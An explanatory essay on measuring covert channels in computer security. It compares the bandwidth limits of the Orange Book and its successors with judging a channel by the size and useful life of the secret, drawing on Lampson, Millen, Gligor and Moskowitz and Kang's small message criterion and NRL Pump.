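# Judging a covert channel by the size of the secret or by its bandwidth

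## What a covert channel is and how its severity can be measured

A covert channel is a hidden path by which data leaves a computer system against its owners' wishes. A sender inside the system, usually a malicious program, signals to a receiver outside through something the designers never intended for communication, such as how full a disk is or how busy a processor is. Computer scientists have studied such channels since the early 1970s, at first mainly for machines that ran secret and unclassified work side by side. They have usually rated a channel by its speed in bits per second. The alternative is to consider how many bits of the secret a thief needs, how long those bits stay useful, and how much harm their release would do. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same channel, because a cryptographic key is a few hundred bits long, while the weights of a large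 AI model (its learned numbers) run to trillions of bits.

### The confinement problem

The idea goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own confidential data, as when a firm feeds its accounts to a tax calculator. The customer can stop the program from reading anything else, but it is much harder to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program miscalculates, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of making a program unable to leak data.

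Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones, in which the program writes the data to a file that its owner can read or sends the owner a message. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to see the bill. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Or the program could vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program belonging to the owner could watch the system speed up and slow down. Other people's work would add noise to that signal, but with the right coding, the message would still get through as long as the program had any effect on the system, though it may get through very slowly.

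Blocking such a leak completely means disguising everything the program does to the machine, for instance by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but possibly expensive. He suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage take the less expensive option and "bound the capacity of the covert channels", and the habit of judging channels by rate began with this compromise.

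Lampson used the word "covert" only for leaks through system load. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book (US Department of Defense, 1985), later applied it to any channel that a process can use to transfer information against the system's security policy, and divided such channels into two types.

In a storage channel, one process changes something that the machine stores and another process reads the change. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen (1999) recalls first encountering one at a project meeting, just after he had proved mathematically that the system obeyed its formal access rules. The system's designer explained how a program with a high clearance could signal to one with a low clearance by using up the disk quota. The low-clearance program tries to save a file, and reads a 1 if the disk is full or a 0 if the file saves. The access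 rules don't prevent this because neither program opens the other's files.

In a timing channel, the sender communicates by changing how long operations take. For example, it can keep the processor busy for one second to send a 1 and idle for the next to send a 0. The receiver repeats a routine task and notes when it runs slowly. A backup that makes a video call stutter has the same kind of effect, but unintentionally.

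That exception separates a covert channel from a side channel. In a side channel, an attacker works out a secret from the timing, power use or similar effects of an honest program, without inside help. For example, a careless password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer the more of the guess is right. A covert channel needs a planted sender, which can choose what to send and how to encode it. This demands a lot of an attacker, who, by Millen's account, must plant a Trojan horse (a malicious program inside a useful one), have it find the sensitive data and leak it over a long period, run a cooperating receiver at the same time, and set off no alarms. Millen reports that nobody answered the question of whether a malicious party had actually tried this for years, until Bob Morris said "Yes" at a workshop.

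(Lampson's bill fits neither type. There the channel is a permitted one and only the message is contraband, which people now call information hiding or steganography. Its hidden bits count in the same way as any others.)

### Bits, capacity and "bandwidth"

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Eight bits make a byte, and a terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. Engineers usually give storage in bytes and leak rates in bits per second, so comparing them without converting units gives a result that is off by a factor of eight.

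Noise lowers the rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. If one bit in ten arrives wrong, the sender has to add redundancy, which takes time. For example, sending every bit three times and taking the majority value removes many of the errors but cuts the rate to a third. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that more sophisticated codes do far better, up to a fixed limit called the channel's capacity. Capacity is the highest rate at which long messages can be sent with as few errors as desired.

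*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected this theory to computer security. Existing models of secure systems could show whether information flowed from one user to another, but not how much. Millen treated the whole computer as a Shannon channel, in which the sender's actions are the input, the receiver's observations are the output, and all other users' activity is the noise.

His worked example is a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. The sender flips it or doesn't, and the receiver looks. If nobody else touches the switch, each look yields one bit. If the others are as likely to flip it an odd number of times as an even number, the receiver learns nothing and the capacity is zero. In between, let q be the probability that the others' flips cancel out. Then

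C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per look.

At q = 0.9 the capacity is about 0.53 bits per look, so interference one time in ten removes nearly half the capacity. The rate in bits per second also depends on how often the receiver looks. A receiver who looks once a day may get a whole bit each time and still have a rate close to zero.

Capacity therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the other users, and Millen warned that the figures vary widely with those assumptions. Evaluators dealt with this by assuming the worst case. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) has them calculate as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves, although other processes can cut the real rate by up to about 75%. On one desktop computer of the period, the method gives a maximum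 of 47.63 bits per second for one storage channel and 0.512 for another.

Most writers on covert channels call the rate "bandwidth", though strictly, as in radio and telephony, bandwidth is the width of a band of frequencies, in hertz. A wider band can carry more bits per second, so people began using the word for the rate as well. Gligor admits that this is "an abuse of terminology" but keeps it. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, wanted the word dropped. They pointed to Shannon's formula for a noisy analogue channel, C = W log₂(1 + P/N), in which the capacity C depends on the signal power P and the noise power N as well as the bandwidth W. They were right, but the Orange Book had already used "bandwidth" for bits per second, and the usage continued.

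### From rate to time

Given a rate, the basic arithmetic is short:

time to leak = bits needed ÷ rate.

A covert channel that carries 1 bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. At the same rate, leaking one terabyte of model weights takes 8 trillion seconds, or about 250,000 years. The table also includes a greyscale image (512 by 512 pixels, 8 bits per pixel) and two faster channels.

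| Secret | Bits | At 1 bit/s | At 1,000 bits/s | At 1,000,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.26 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| One image | 2.1 million | 24 days | 35 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |

The weights are about 30 billion times larger than the key. A defender who worries only about the weights could tolerate a channel of several thousand bits per second, but that channel could leak any of the defender's keys in a fraction of a second.

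"Bits needed" can refer to either of two sizes. The nominal size of a secret is the number of bits it takes up in storage. Its effective size is the fewest bits a thief must receive to get what makes it valuable. An eight-character password typically takes up 64 bits. But if its owner picked it from a list of a million common passwords, and the thief has the list, about 20 bits are enough to identify it. A thief has no such shortcut for a randomly generated key, so its two sizes are practically the same.

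The severity of a leak also depends on how long the thief has. A stolen secret is worth having only for a limited time, called its useful life, and somebody may notice the leak and stop it. *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016), a thesis on signalling between computers with no connection to each other, accounts for detection by defining a channel's "covertness" as the amount of data that can leak before anyone detects it. If that amount were 10,000 bits, the thief could take 39 keys of 256 bits but only a negligible fraction of a large model.

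A complete theft succeeds if the transfer time, which is the secret's effective size divided by the channel's rate, is shorter than both the secret's useful life and the time to detection. The harm from a successful theft depends on the secret's value, which has no fixed relation to its size and cannot be calculated from these quantities.

### Rate first, or secret first

The argument for rate as a general measure is that a designer can know it before knowing what the secret will be. The Department of Defense held that low-bandwidth channels are a lower threat than high-bandwidth ones, and suggested limits in bits per second. Its evaluators were rating commercial operating systems for sale across the government. They deliberately did not consider what buyers would use the systems for, since the sensitivity of the data was covered in a separate assessment of each installation. They couldn't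 judge a channel against the size of the secret because there was no secret yet, but they could measure a rate, and a second evaluator could repeat the measurement. There is also a reasonable logical argument that, whatever the secret turns out to be, the faster of two steady channels delivers a long message sooner, so halving a rate doubles the thief's wait.

This justifies slowing channels down, but it doesn't settle how slow they must be. The other position is that a rate means nothing until we know what the secret is. Gligor illustrates this with two imaginary installations. The first processes satellite images of crops, up to 10,000 frames of the size in the table, and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. A frame leaks in roughly 200 seconds, so an hour yields 18 frames, less than 0.2% of the collection, and a leak that has to run for hours will very probably show up in the audit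 records. Gligor calls the threat negligible. The second installation generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session, and its channel is 100,000 times slower, at 0.1 bits per second. A key leaks in under 11 minutes, when most of the session remains, and there is a fair chance that nobody notices. Gligor would lower the limit for this installation to about 0.002 bits per second, roughly the size of the key divided by its useful life.

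The first half of that example is weaker than the second because it assumes that the harm grows with the share of the collection stolen. That is plausible for crop surveys, but if an attacker wants one particular frame, the channel can leak it in 200 seconds. This strengthens the general point, because our judgment of the same channel now depends on what the images contain.

Gligor also doubts that a channel's bandwidth predicts whether an intruder would choose it. Processor-scheduling channels could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on fast workstations of the time, but background activity makes them hard to use. Because it is noiseless, the file-system channel measured at about half a bit per second is a more likely choice, although it is also easier to audit, which may deter an intruder.

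These critics all keep rate as one of their measures. Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone can badly mislead when the message is short, and want the message's length, its accuracy and the time allowed considered alongside it. The drawback of their approach, and of Gligor's, is that somebody has to analyse the threat for each installation and repeat the analysis when the machine is given new work.

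*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* proposes classifying systems by the kind of leak that compromises them. A fixed-source system is compromised once some small, fixed amount of information escapes. A continuous-source system is compromised only when information leaks at a high enough rate. A key store is a fixed-source system, and a live video feed would be a continuous-source one. Many real machines are both because they hold bulk data and the keys that protect it. On these machines, the keys will usually set the stricter limit on leakage.

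## The Orange Book's limits in bits per second

The best-known limits on covert channels come from the Orange Book, a scheme for grading how far a buyer could trust a computer system with classified data. The US government's computer security centre first published it on 15 August 1983. In December 1985 the Department of Defense adopted it, with a few changes, as a standard for all its systems. Evaluators placed each system in one of four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest). The middle divisions had numbered classes.

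The Orange Book required covert channel analysis only for its three highest classes, B2, B3 and A1. To reach B2, a developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels, measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each, and give administrators a way to audit their use by logging it for later inspection. B3 also required a search for timing channels, and A1 required the analysis to use formal mathematical methods. Such a search would achieve nothing in division C, where users decide for themselves who may read their files. A malicious program running in a user's name can give those files away through ordinary operations, so, as Gligor points out, asking how it might leak them covertly is not meaningful.

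### The three thresholds

None of these requirements includes a maximum rate. The Department put its figures in a separate section of advice, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which was meant to give developers an idea of how high a "high" bandwidth is. There are three:

- A channel that exceeds 100 bits per second has a high bandwidth, and a system that holds classified or sensitive data at several levels should not contain one.
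- A channel with a maximum of less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most application environments.
- Wherever possible, administrators should be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The figure of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals, which printed about ten characters a second. The Department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally output it. This comparison has little to do with harm. It makes most sense if the secret is text, since people read text at terminals, and it was bound to become dated. By 1993 Gligor was already describing those terminals as old.

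The limit of 1 bit per second is a compromise to preserve performance. Multilevel systems had slow channels built deep into their design, and slowing them further often slowed the machine for honest users too. The Department believed that auditing did not affect performance in this way, so it could set the audit threshold ten times lower.

In Gligor's examples, the penalty for limiting a channel varied greatly between channels. Many systems gave each new program the next number in sequence, and a receiver could tell from gaps in the sequence whether the sender had started a program. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but a designer could reduce it to almost nothing, with a negligible penalty, by handing out the numbers at random. The penalty was also small for slowing channels that depend on using up a resource, such as disk space. The designer could delay the error message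 that appears when the resource runs out, which honest users rarely see. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clock that programs can read, reduced performance by 5–6% on one VAX computer. The penalty could be much larger on a machine with several processors, which could block some timing channels by running only programs of the same classification at any one moment. With a mixed workload, this might leave all the processors but one idle.

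So cost is a good reason to tolerate some channels at 1 bit per second, but not all of them. Gligor's version of the guideline takes this into account. Designers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever they can, slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less where possible, provide auditing for whatever is still above 0.1, and ignore anything slower. Even under this stricter reading, a system with faster channels could pass. Gligor concedes that the two figures are "not justified based on any specific policy".

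### A DES key and a large file

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's standard cipher when the Department chose these limits. A DES key has 64 bits, but eight of them are check bits that anyone can calculate from the others, so a thief needs only 56. The table compares the key with a page of text (2,000 characters) and a 10-megabyte file, which would have filled the hard disk of an IBM PC XT, a 1983 business computer.

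| Secret | Bits | At 100 bits/s ("high" above this) | At 1 bit/s ("acceptable" below this) | At 0.1 bits/s (auditable above this) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES key | 56 | 0.56 seconds | 56 seconds | 9 minutes 20 seconds |
| Page of text | 16,000 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10-megabyte file | 80 million | 9 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |

The limits work well for the file. A channel just inside the acceptable range would need about two and a half years to leak it, and somebody would probably notice the leak or replace the machine before then. But the same channel leaks a DES key in about a minute. Even at 1 bit in 10 seconds, where the guideline no longer calls for auditing, the key leaks in less than ten minutes.

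A real channel can have this problem even when its bandwidth is well within the acceptable range. The slower of the two storage channels that Gligor measured on a desktop computer ran at 0.512 bits per second. At that rate, it could leak a DES key in 109 seconds.

Suppose a 56-bit key stays in use for a day. To keep a thief from getting all of it, the channel must run at less than 56 ÷ 86,400, or about 0.00065 bits per second. That is roughly 1,500 times slower than the acceptable rate and 150 times slower than the audit threshold.

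The file is also less safe than the table suggests. If its owner has encrypted it with the DES key and the thief can get the encrypted copy another way, the covert channel has to carry only the 56-bit key, which takes 56 seconds instead of two and a half years.

Auditing helps much more with files than with keys. A file that takes months to leak gives an administrator many chances to spot the leak, but a key will usually be gone before anyone reads that day's logs. The administrator can then replace the key, but that doesn't protect messages the thief recorded while the old one was in use. The Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit storage channels, and left administrators to decide whether to do it. Even if they do, they generally can't tell from the logs what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. Gligor notes that some timing channels are impractical to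 audit at all.

### Channels used together, and channels that work once

The thresholds apply to each channel separately, but a malicious program can use several. Gligor calls this aggregation, and it raises the total rate in two ways.

The first way is to save time on handovers. On Gligor's desktop computer, a bit on the faster storage channel took an average of 12.1 milliseconds to read and 3.05 to set, and passing control from the sender to the receiver and back took another 6. The total was 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second. If the sender sets several channels before each handover, the 6 milliseconds are spread over several bits. Gligor approximates this by ignoring the handover time, which would raise this channel to about 66 bits per second.

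Programs can also run channels in parallel, in which case Gligor adds their rates, though not all channels combine in this way. Ten channels of 0.1 bits per second, none of which needs auditing, could together carry 1 bit per second. A hundred channels of just under 1 bit per second each could approach the rate that the Department considered high. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended that developers consider aggregation, but Gligor advises them to do so and says that any analysis of the threat at a particular site needs to include it.

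A transient channel is one that transfers a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist. Bandwidth calculations normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely, so it would seem that transient ones don't matter. Gligor's answer is that they do matter if they can leak a large volume of data. This is a step in the right direction because it judges the channel by an amount instead of a rate, but "large" is the wrong test for keys. A channel that carries 56 bits once and then disappears has leaked a complete DES key, while its average rate over a long period is practically zero. (Moskowitz and Kang's critique of capacity turns on the same kind of problem.)

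### Limits that depend on the data

Under the threat analysis that Gligor prefers to fixed limits, the tolerable bandwidth does depend on the sensitivity of the data. The limit is 10,000 bits per second for his crop-image site and 0.002 for his key-generating site, a difference of a factor of five million. The limit for the keys is one-fiftieth of the Orange Book's audit threshold, so a developer who followed the guideline could have ignored a channel that was far too fast for the key-generating site.

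At the crop site, information about the source of the images may have a higher classification than the images themselves. Gligor suggests that trusted software may need to process this information separately, which keeps it away from any program that might leak it. He doesn't lower the limit for the whole site. Separate processing often protects a small secret better than slowing down every channel on the machine.

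Whether a channel is acceptable also depends on who could receive the leak. Gligor would accept channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second in a B2 system that processes only Secret and Top Secret information, if nothing can leak below the Secret level. Those rates are at least ten times the rate the Department called high. He thinks the same rates may be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of classifications, where Top Secret information might reach people with much lower clearances.

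The Department handled sensitivity through the choice of class instead. The wider the range of classifications on a machine, the higher the class of system it needed. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains the reasoning behind the separate guidance on applying the criteria in specific environments. A higher class required a more thorough search for channels, but the three bandwidth thresholds were the same for B2, B3 and A1. A buyer with very sensitive keys could therefore buy a system of the highest class whose developer had found every channel, proved things about them mathematically, and left one running at half a bit per second, as the criteria allowed.

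Evaluators can't know where a system will be used, so Gligor leaves the choice of tolerable rates to the accreditors, who approve a system for use at a particular site. He has the vendor build adjustable delays into the system and the evaluators check the measured rates. Administrators can also lengthen the delays when the operating system moves to faster hardware and its channels speed up.

### What replaced the numbers

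The Orange Book's successor is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It calls covert channels "illicit information flows" and has no equivalent of the Orange Book's figures of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second. In the current version, Common Criteria (2022), the relevant requirement is FDP_IFF.3, "Limited illicit information flows". It is a single sentence with three blanks, for the security policy the product enforces, the types of illicit flow it limits, and the maximum capacity it allows them.

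Whoever writes a protection profile or a security target fills in the blanks. A protection profile lists the requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, and often comes from a government or a group of buyers. A security target describes what one product does and usually comes from its vendor. The writer can enter 100 bits per second or 0.002, and the requirement does not oblige them to base the figure on the secrets the product will protect.

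Related requirements cover the rest of the old guideline in the same way. Under FDP_IFF.4, the author also lists types of flow that the product must prevent completely. FDP_IFF.5 allows no illicit flows, and comes with a warning that eliminating them may leave the product with less functionality than its users want. FDP_IFF.6 replaces the audit threshold. It requires the product to monitor any illicit flow that exceeds a specified capacity, and again leaves that figure blank.

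The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar change in its catalogue of security controls. One optional measure, as listed in csf.tools' *SC-31*, is to reduce the maximum bandwidth of covert channels to "organization-defined values". The reason for not requiring zero has hardly changed since 1985. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, covert channels usually can't be eliminated completely without significant effects on performance. Here, though, the organisation that runs the system chooses the limit, and it is better placed than a vendor to know what secrets the system holds.

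SPARTA's *SC-31(3)* also lists measuring the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's operational environment, whereas Orange Book evaluators assumed the worst case. Measuring on site gives a more realistic figure, but it holds only for that site's workload, and an attacker could wait for a quiet night, when the channel runs faster.

### The case for a fixed rate

Leaving the number blank lets a vendor who writes its own security target fill in whatever rate the product already achieves. The product will then meet its target without being especially secure. A fixed limit takes that choice away from the vendor and lets buyers compare products.

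Evaluators can also test whether a channel stays within a fixed limit. To make the measurements repeatable, Gligor asks developers to document the processor, the memory, the configuration and how the system was started. The time it takes to switch between programs is hard to measure, so he recommends repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. No comparable procedure exists for checking whether an accreditor has correctly judged the value of a secret.

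Perhaps the best argument for a fixed rate is that it doesn't require a list of secrets, which is easy to get wrong. At Gligor's crop site, for example, a machine with several users will normally hold passwords as well as images, and perhaps encryption keys. An accreditor who considered only the images would have approved the site's channel, even though it would leak a DES key in 5.6 milliseconds.

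This is a good reason to have some limit that applies whatever is on the machine, but a much weaker reason for the limits the Department chose. A limit meant to protect secrets that nobody thought to list has to be low enough to protect a key, and 1 bit per second is about 1,500 times too high for a DES key used for a day. The Department could hardly have set a general limit low enough to protect such a key, since it already thought it impractical to get many channels below 1 bit per second.

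## The small message criterion and the zero-capacity channel that leaks

Even a much lower limit in bits per second would miss some dangerous channels. A channel can leak quickly at first and then slow down or stop, so its capacity, a long-run average, can be zero. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed this with two small examples in their 1994 paper and proposed a second test, the "small message criterion", to use alongside capacity.

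### Two channels with zero capacity

They measure time in ticks, where a tick is any fixed unit, such as a millisecond. Their first channel has no noise and carries one bit each time the sender uses it. The first use takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on, so the nth use takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ ticks. The total time for n bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

The average rate over those n bits is therefore n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. The rate is 1 after one bit, about 0.27 after four, about 0.01 after ten, and about 0.00002 after twenty. Each extra bit adds one to the top of the fraction and roughly doubles the bottom, so the rate tends to zero. The channel's capacity is that limit, so it is zero even though every bit arrives correctly and the first four take only 15 ticks.

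The danger depends heavily on the size of the secret. If a tick lasts a millisecond, leaking 20 bits, enough to pick out one password from a list of a million, takes about 17 minutes. Leaking 30 bits takes 12 days, 40 bits takes 35 years, and a 56-bit DES key takes more than two million years. Zero capacity is therefore a misleading measure of the risk to the password, though not of the risk to the key.

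The second is a transient channel, which carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its average rate over T ticks is 100 ÷ T, which also tends to zero, but the first tick is enough to leak a DES key.

Capacity misses these leaks because it describes the limit of very long messages. If a channel leaks B bits in an initial burst and then C bits per tick, it has leaked B + CT bits after T ticks, an average of C + B/T per tick. As T grows, B/T approaches zero, whether B is 4 or a billion, so the capacity is C. Ignoring the burst does no harm if the thief wants a file far larger than B, but if the secret is no larger than B, the burst alone can leak all of it.

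Capacity can also make a short leak look easier than it is. Shannon proved that some code gets close to capacity, but Moskowitz and Kang point out that the code may be long and complicated. A short message has no room for such a code. Suppose other users interfere with Millen's switch one time in ten. One look then gives the right answer 90% of the time, the majority of three looks 97%, and the majority of five 99%. The receiver is never certain, although the capacity of 0.53 bits per look might suggest that two looks are enough to convey a single bit reliably. For some secrets, 90% is good enough.

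### Length, time and fidelity

The small message criterion therefore has three parts: the length of the message (n bits), the time it takes to leak (τ), and its fidelity on arrival (ρ per cent). A system's owners would use it to tell the designers which combinations are tolerable. Time matters because the owners may worry about ten bits that leak in a second but not about ten bits that take a week. Fidelity matters because a short message may be harmless if it is garbled enough.

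Moskowitz and Kang wanted owners to be able to tighten the criterion as messages became more sensitive, accepting slower performance in return. They also wanted security policies to distinguish "High" information from "Very High" or "Critical". They didn't claim the underlying idea was new, and credited earlier remarks by Robert Morris. They also thought a theorem by Randy Browne had already captured the essence of sending a message in a limited time.

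They set no numerical limits, though, and did not define fidelity. It could mean the share of bits that arrive correctly or the chance that the whole message does. If each of ten bits has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. But a key can be stolen even if some of its bits arrive wrong. A 56-bit key with 10% of its bits wrong has five or six errors, and a thief can find the right key in at most about 37 million tries, so an owner who tolerated the leak because of those errors would still lose the key.

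### A short order and a long file

Suppose a headquarters has ordered a strike on one of 16 sites in 12 hours. The choice of site is a 4-bit message with a useful life of 12 hours, and an enemy with no information would guess it correctly 6.25% of the time. The headquarters sets its criterion at 4 bits, 12 hours and 10% fidelity, where fidelity is the enemy's chance of naming the right site. Under this very strict criterion, the system must not leak even one reliable bit in the 12 hours, because that bit would halve the list of sites and raise the enemy's chance to 12.5%.

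The 10-megabyte file from the previous section has 80 million bits. Suppose its owner wants to keep it secret for a year and sets the criterion at 80 million bits, one year and 99% of bits correct. (If the file is plain text, getting 1% of the bits wrong spoils about 8% of the characters, and a thief could still read most of it.) A steady channel meets this criterion if it runs at less than about 2.5 bits per second. A channel just under that rate would still let a thief take most of the file within the year, so a careful owner would add limits for a chapter or a page.

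The table compares three channels. The first is an ordinary steady one, slow enough to be acceptable under the Orange Book's guideline.

| Channel | Capacity | Time to leak the order | Time to leak the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, half a bit per second | 0.5 bits/s | 8 seconds | 5 years |
| Each bit takes twice as long as the last, starting at 1 millisecond | 0 | 15 milliseconds | Practically never |
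| 100 bits in the first millisecond, then noise | 0 | 1 millisecond at most | Never |

All three channels meet the criterion for the file but fail the criterion for the order. Ranked by capacity, the steady channel would be the worst, although it takes hundreds of times longer than either of the others to leak the order.

### Why designers keep the channel

Moskowitz and Kang argued that practical systems could never be completely free of covert channels. One of their examples is a payroll database in which the hours worked are classified low and the pay calculation is classified high. The main program asks the pay program to calculate the week's pay, waits for a reply, and then resets the hours to zero. A malicious pay program can signal by varying when it replies.

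Other researchers had proposed a version with no covert channel, which sends an empty reply at once and keeps old copies of the hours for the pay program to read later. But storage is limited, so the database eventually has to delete the old copies, and the main program can no longer confirm whether the pay program received the request. If the request is lost, the main program resets the hours anyway, and somebody's pay may be wrong.

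For a second database, they calculated the penalty for weakening a channel instead of removing it. This database keeps copies of its low-level data at higher levels. When a low-level user, Low, wants to change something, every higher user must vote to commit, and a single vote to abort blocks the change. A malicious higher user, High, can therefore send a 1 by voting to abort and a 0 by voting to commit.

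A 1 always gets through, but a 0 gets through only if none of the n other users aborts. If each of them aborts with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. A designer can add noise by raising p, perhaps by making the system abort at random, but this also blocks honest changes. With no spies, all n + 2 users have to agree, and Low needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺² attempts to make a change. The table applies the model to a database with 13 other users, where each attempt takes one tick.

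| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity (bits per tick) | Average wait for an honest change (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

The noise slows honest users nearly as much as it slows the spies. Noise of 20% removes 97% of the covert channel's capacity, but it also makes an honest change take 28 times as long.

Moskowitz and Kang did not apply the small message criterion to this channel, but their formulas suggest that the channel would do badly on it. High can repeat the same vote many times, and if Low sees one commit, the bit must be a 0. When p is 20%, 53 attempts convey one bit with at least 95% reliability, and in that time an honest user completes only about two changes. If the designer slowed every attempt until those 53 took 12 hours, an honest user would wait more than six hours for each change. That delay might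 protect the strike order, but hardly anyone could use the database.

### How the pump slows short messages

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a better way to do one common task, passing data up from a low-level system (Low) to a high-level one (High). A trusted device, the pump, sits between the two systems and holds messages in a buffer. When Low sends a message, the pump stores it and returns an acknowledgement after a random delay. The pump separately passes the message to High and deletes it when High acknowledges it. Low gets confirmation that its message is safe but receives nothing directly from High.

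A simple buffer would not be enough, because a malicious High could stop taking messages until the buffer was full. The pump could then accept a new message from Low only when High removed an old one, so High would control when Low got its acknowledgement. If δ is the shortest possible wait, High could send a 0 with a wait of δ and a 1 with a wait of 2δ. The number of different signals that fit into a given time follows the Fibonacci sequence, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden ratio) with each extra δ. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, or about 0.69 bits per δ. With more than two waiting times, the capacity can approach 1 bit per δ.

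The random delays make this much harder. Their average follows a moving average of High's last m response times, so Low sends messages about as fast as High can take them. The buffer rarely fills, and honest users lose very little. If High slows down to signal, the pump also slows Low, which delays the next signal. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this divides the worst-case capacity by at least the number of messages the buffer can hold. They based this estimate on three strategies High might use, not on a general proof.

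The moving average also delays the first signal, which a limit on capacity need not do. To send one clear signal, High has to respond quickly m times to bring the average delay down, pause long enough for the buffer to fill, and then signal. In the strategy that Kang and Moskowitz analysed, this takes at least (2m + 1)δ, which is about two seconds if m is 100 and δ is 10 milliseconds. Moskowitz and Kang therefore presented the pump as a device that helps to meet the small message criterion as well as to lower capacity.

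The choice of random delay matters too. If the delays had a fixed maximum, High could simply wait longer than that, and Low would know for certain that High had caused the delay. The pump uses an exponential distribution, in which very long delays are rare but possible. (A real pump would need some cut-off eventually, so that Low doesn't wait for ever.)

Two seconds is a big improvement on 15 milliseconds but far short of 12 hours. At the same speed, the moving average would have to cover more than two million responses for a single clear signal to take that long. Kang and Moskowitz wanted the average long enough to smooth out individual fluctuations but short enough to reflect the current workload, and an average over two million responses would adapt very slowly. The pump can slow a short message, but its settings depend on which short messages the owner is worried about.

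### What became of the criterion

Moskowitz and Kang, who had proposed the small message criterion, soon returned to capacity. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) studied channels like the database one, but with one symbol that takes longer to send than the other. The first question it listed was whether the capacity is "large enough to be of concern", and its main result was an easier way to calculate that capacity.

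Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) did cite the small message criterion in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, which plans a network version of the pump. They used it to support the view that no realistic device can eliminate all covert communication. Their design still had a covert channel, because the pump has to notify Low when a connection fails, and High can signal by breaking connections on purpose. They dealt with this channel by limiting its rate, however. The pump enforces a minimum time before a connection can restart, which holds the capacity to roughly one bit per connection in each such period, and it logs connections that fail often.

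They expected the logs to expose anybody who tried to send "meaningful amounts of information" in this way. That is reasonable for a file, but not for a short order. With four connections, High could send four bits in one period by breaking some connections and leaving the others alone, and a few failed connections could easily pass for ordinary network trouble. They had meant their small message criterion for this kind of leak, and here they had a real device to apply it to, but they set no limit on the length, time or fidelity of a message.

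The pump did fairly well. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report in *The Pump* that the laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, and that about 60 were in use at Department of Defense sites. They say the goal for covert channels is to reduce capacity as far as possible without compromising performance. Outside researchers judged the pump in similar terms. For example, *The Pump* lists a study by Aldini and Bernardo on measuring the pump's covert channel bandwidth.

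One likely reason the criterion did not become a standard test is that it adds almost no information beyond the rate for a steady channel with little noise, where dividing the length of the message by the rate gives the time. It is most useful for channels that start fast and then slow down or stop. Both of the 1994 examples of such channels were invented, so an evaluator might also have thought them a mathematical curiosity. The pump's broken connections are a more realistic case, since they can send several bits at once and then nothing until the connections restart.

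The criterion was also unfinished. To apply it, an evaluator would have to work out the best a sender could do in a given time and with a given accuracy, starting from the most favourable state of the machine. Moskowitz and Kang gave no general method for this, and they left giving designers actual trade-offs between performance and security to future work. Capacity can also be hard to calculate, but it had an established theory, and Gligor had already set out official procedures for measuring bandwidth in November 1993.

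In 1997, Kang and colleagues counted only a handful of high-assurance multilevel computers from the previous 20 years. They said that organisations rarely used these computers in operations because they were expensive, awkward to use and out of date by the time they passed evaluation. A stricter covert-channel test would have made them even more out of date.

The biggest obstacle was probably that the criterion is very hard to meet if it is strict enough to protect short messages. If the secret is only a few bits long, almost any reply that High can influence can leak it. Evaluators would have had to reject nearly every useful multilevel system or choose limits too lenient to protect short messages. A limit in bits per second let them approve such a system without having to say how short a message it could protect.

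## Equal numbers of leaked bits with unequal damage

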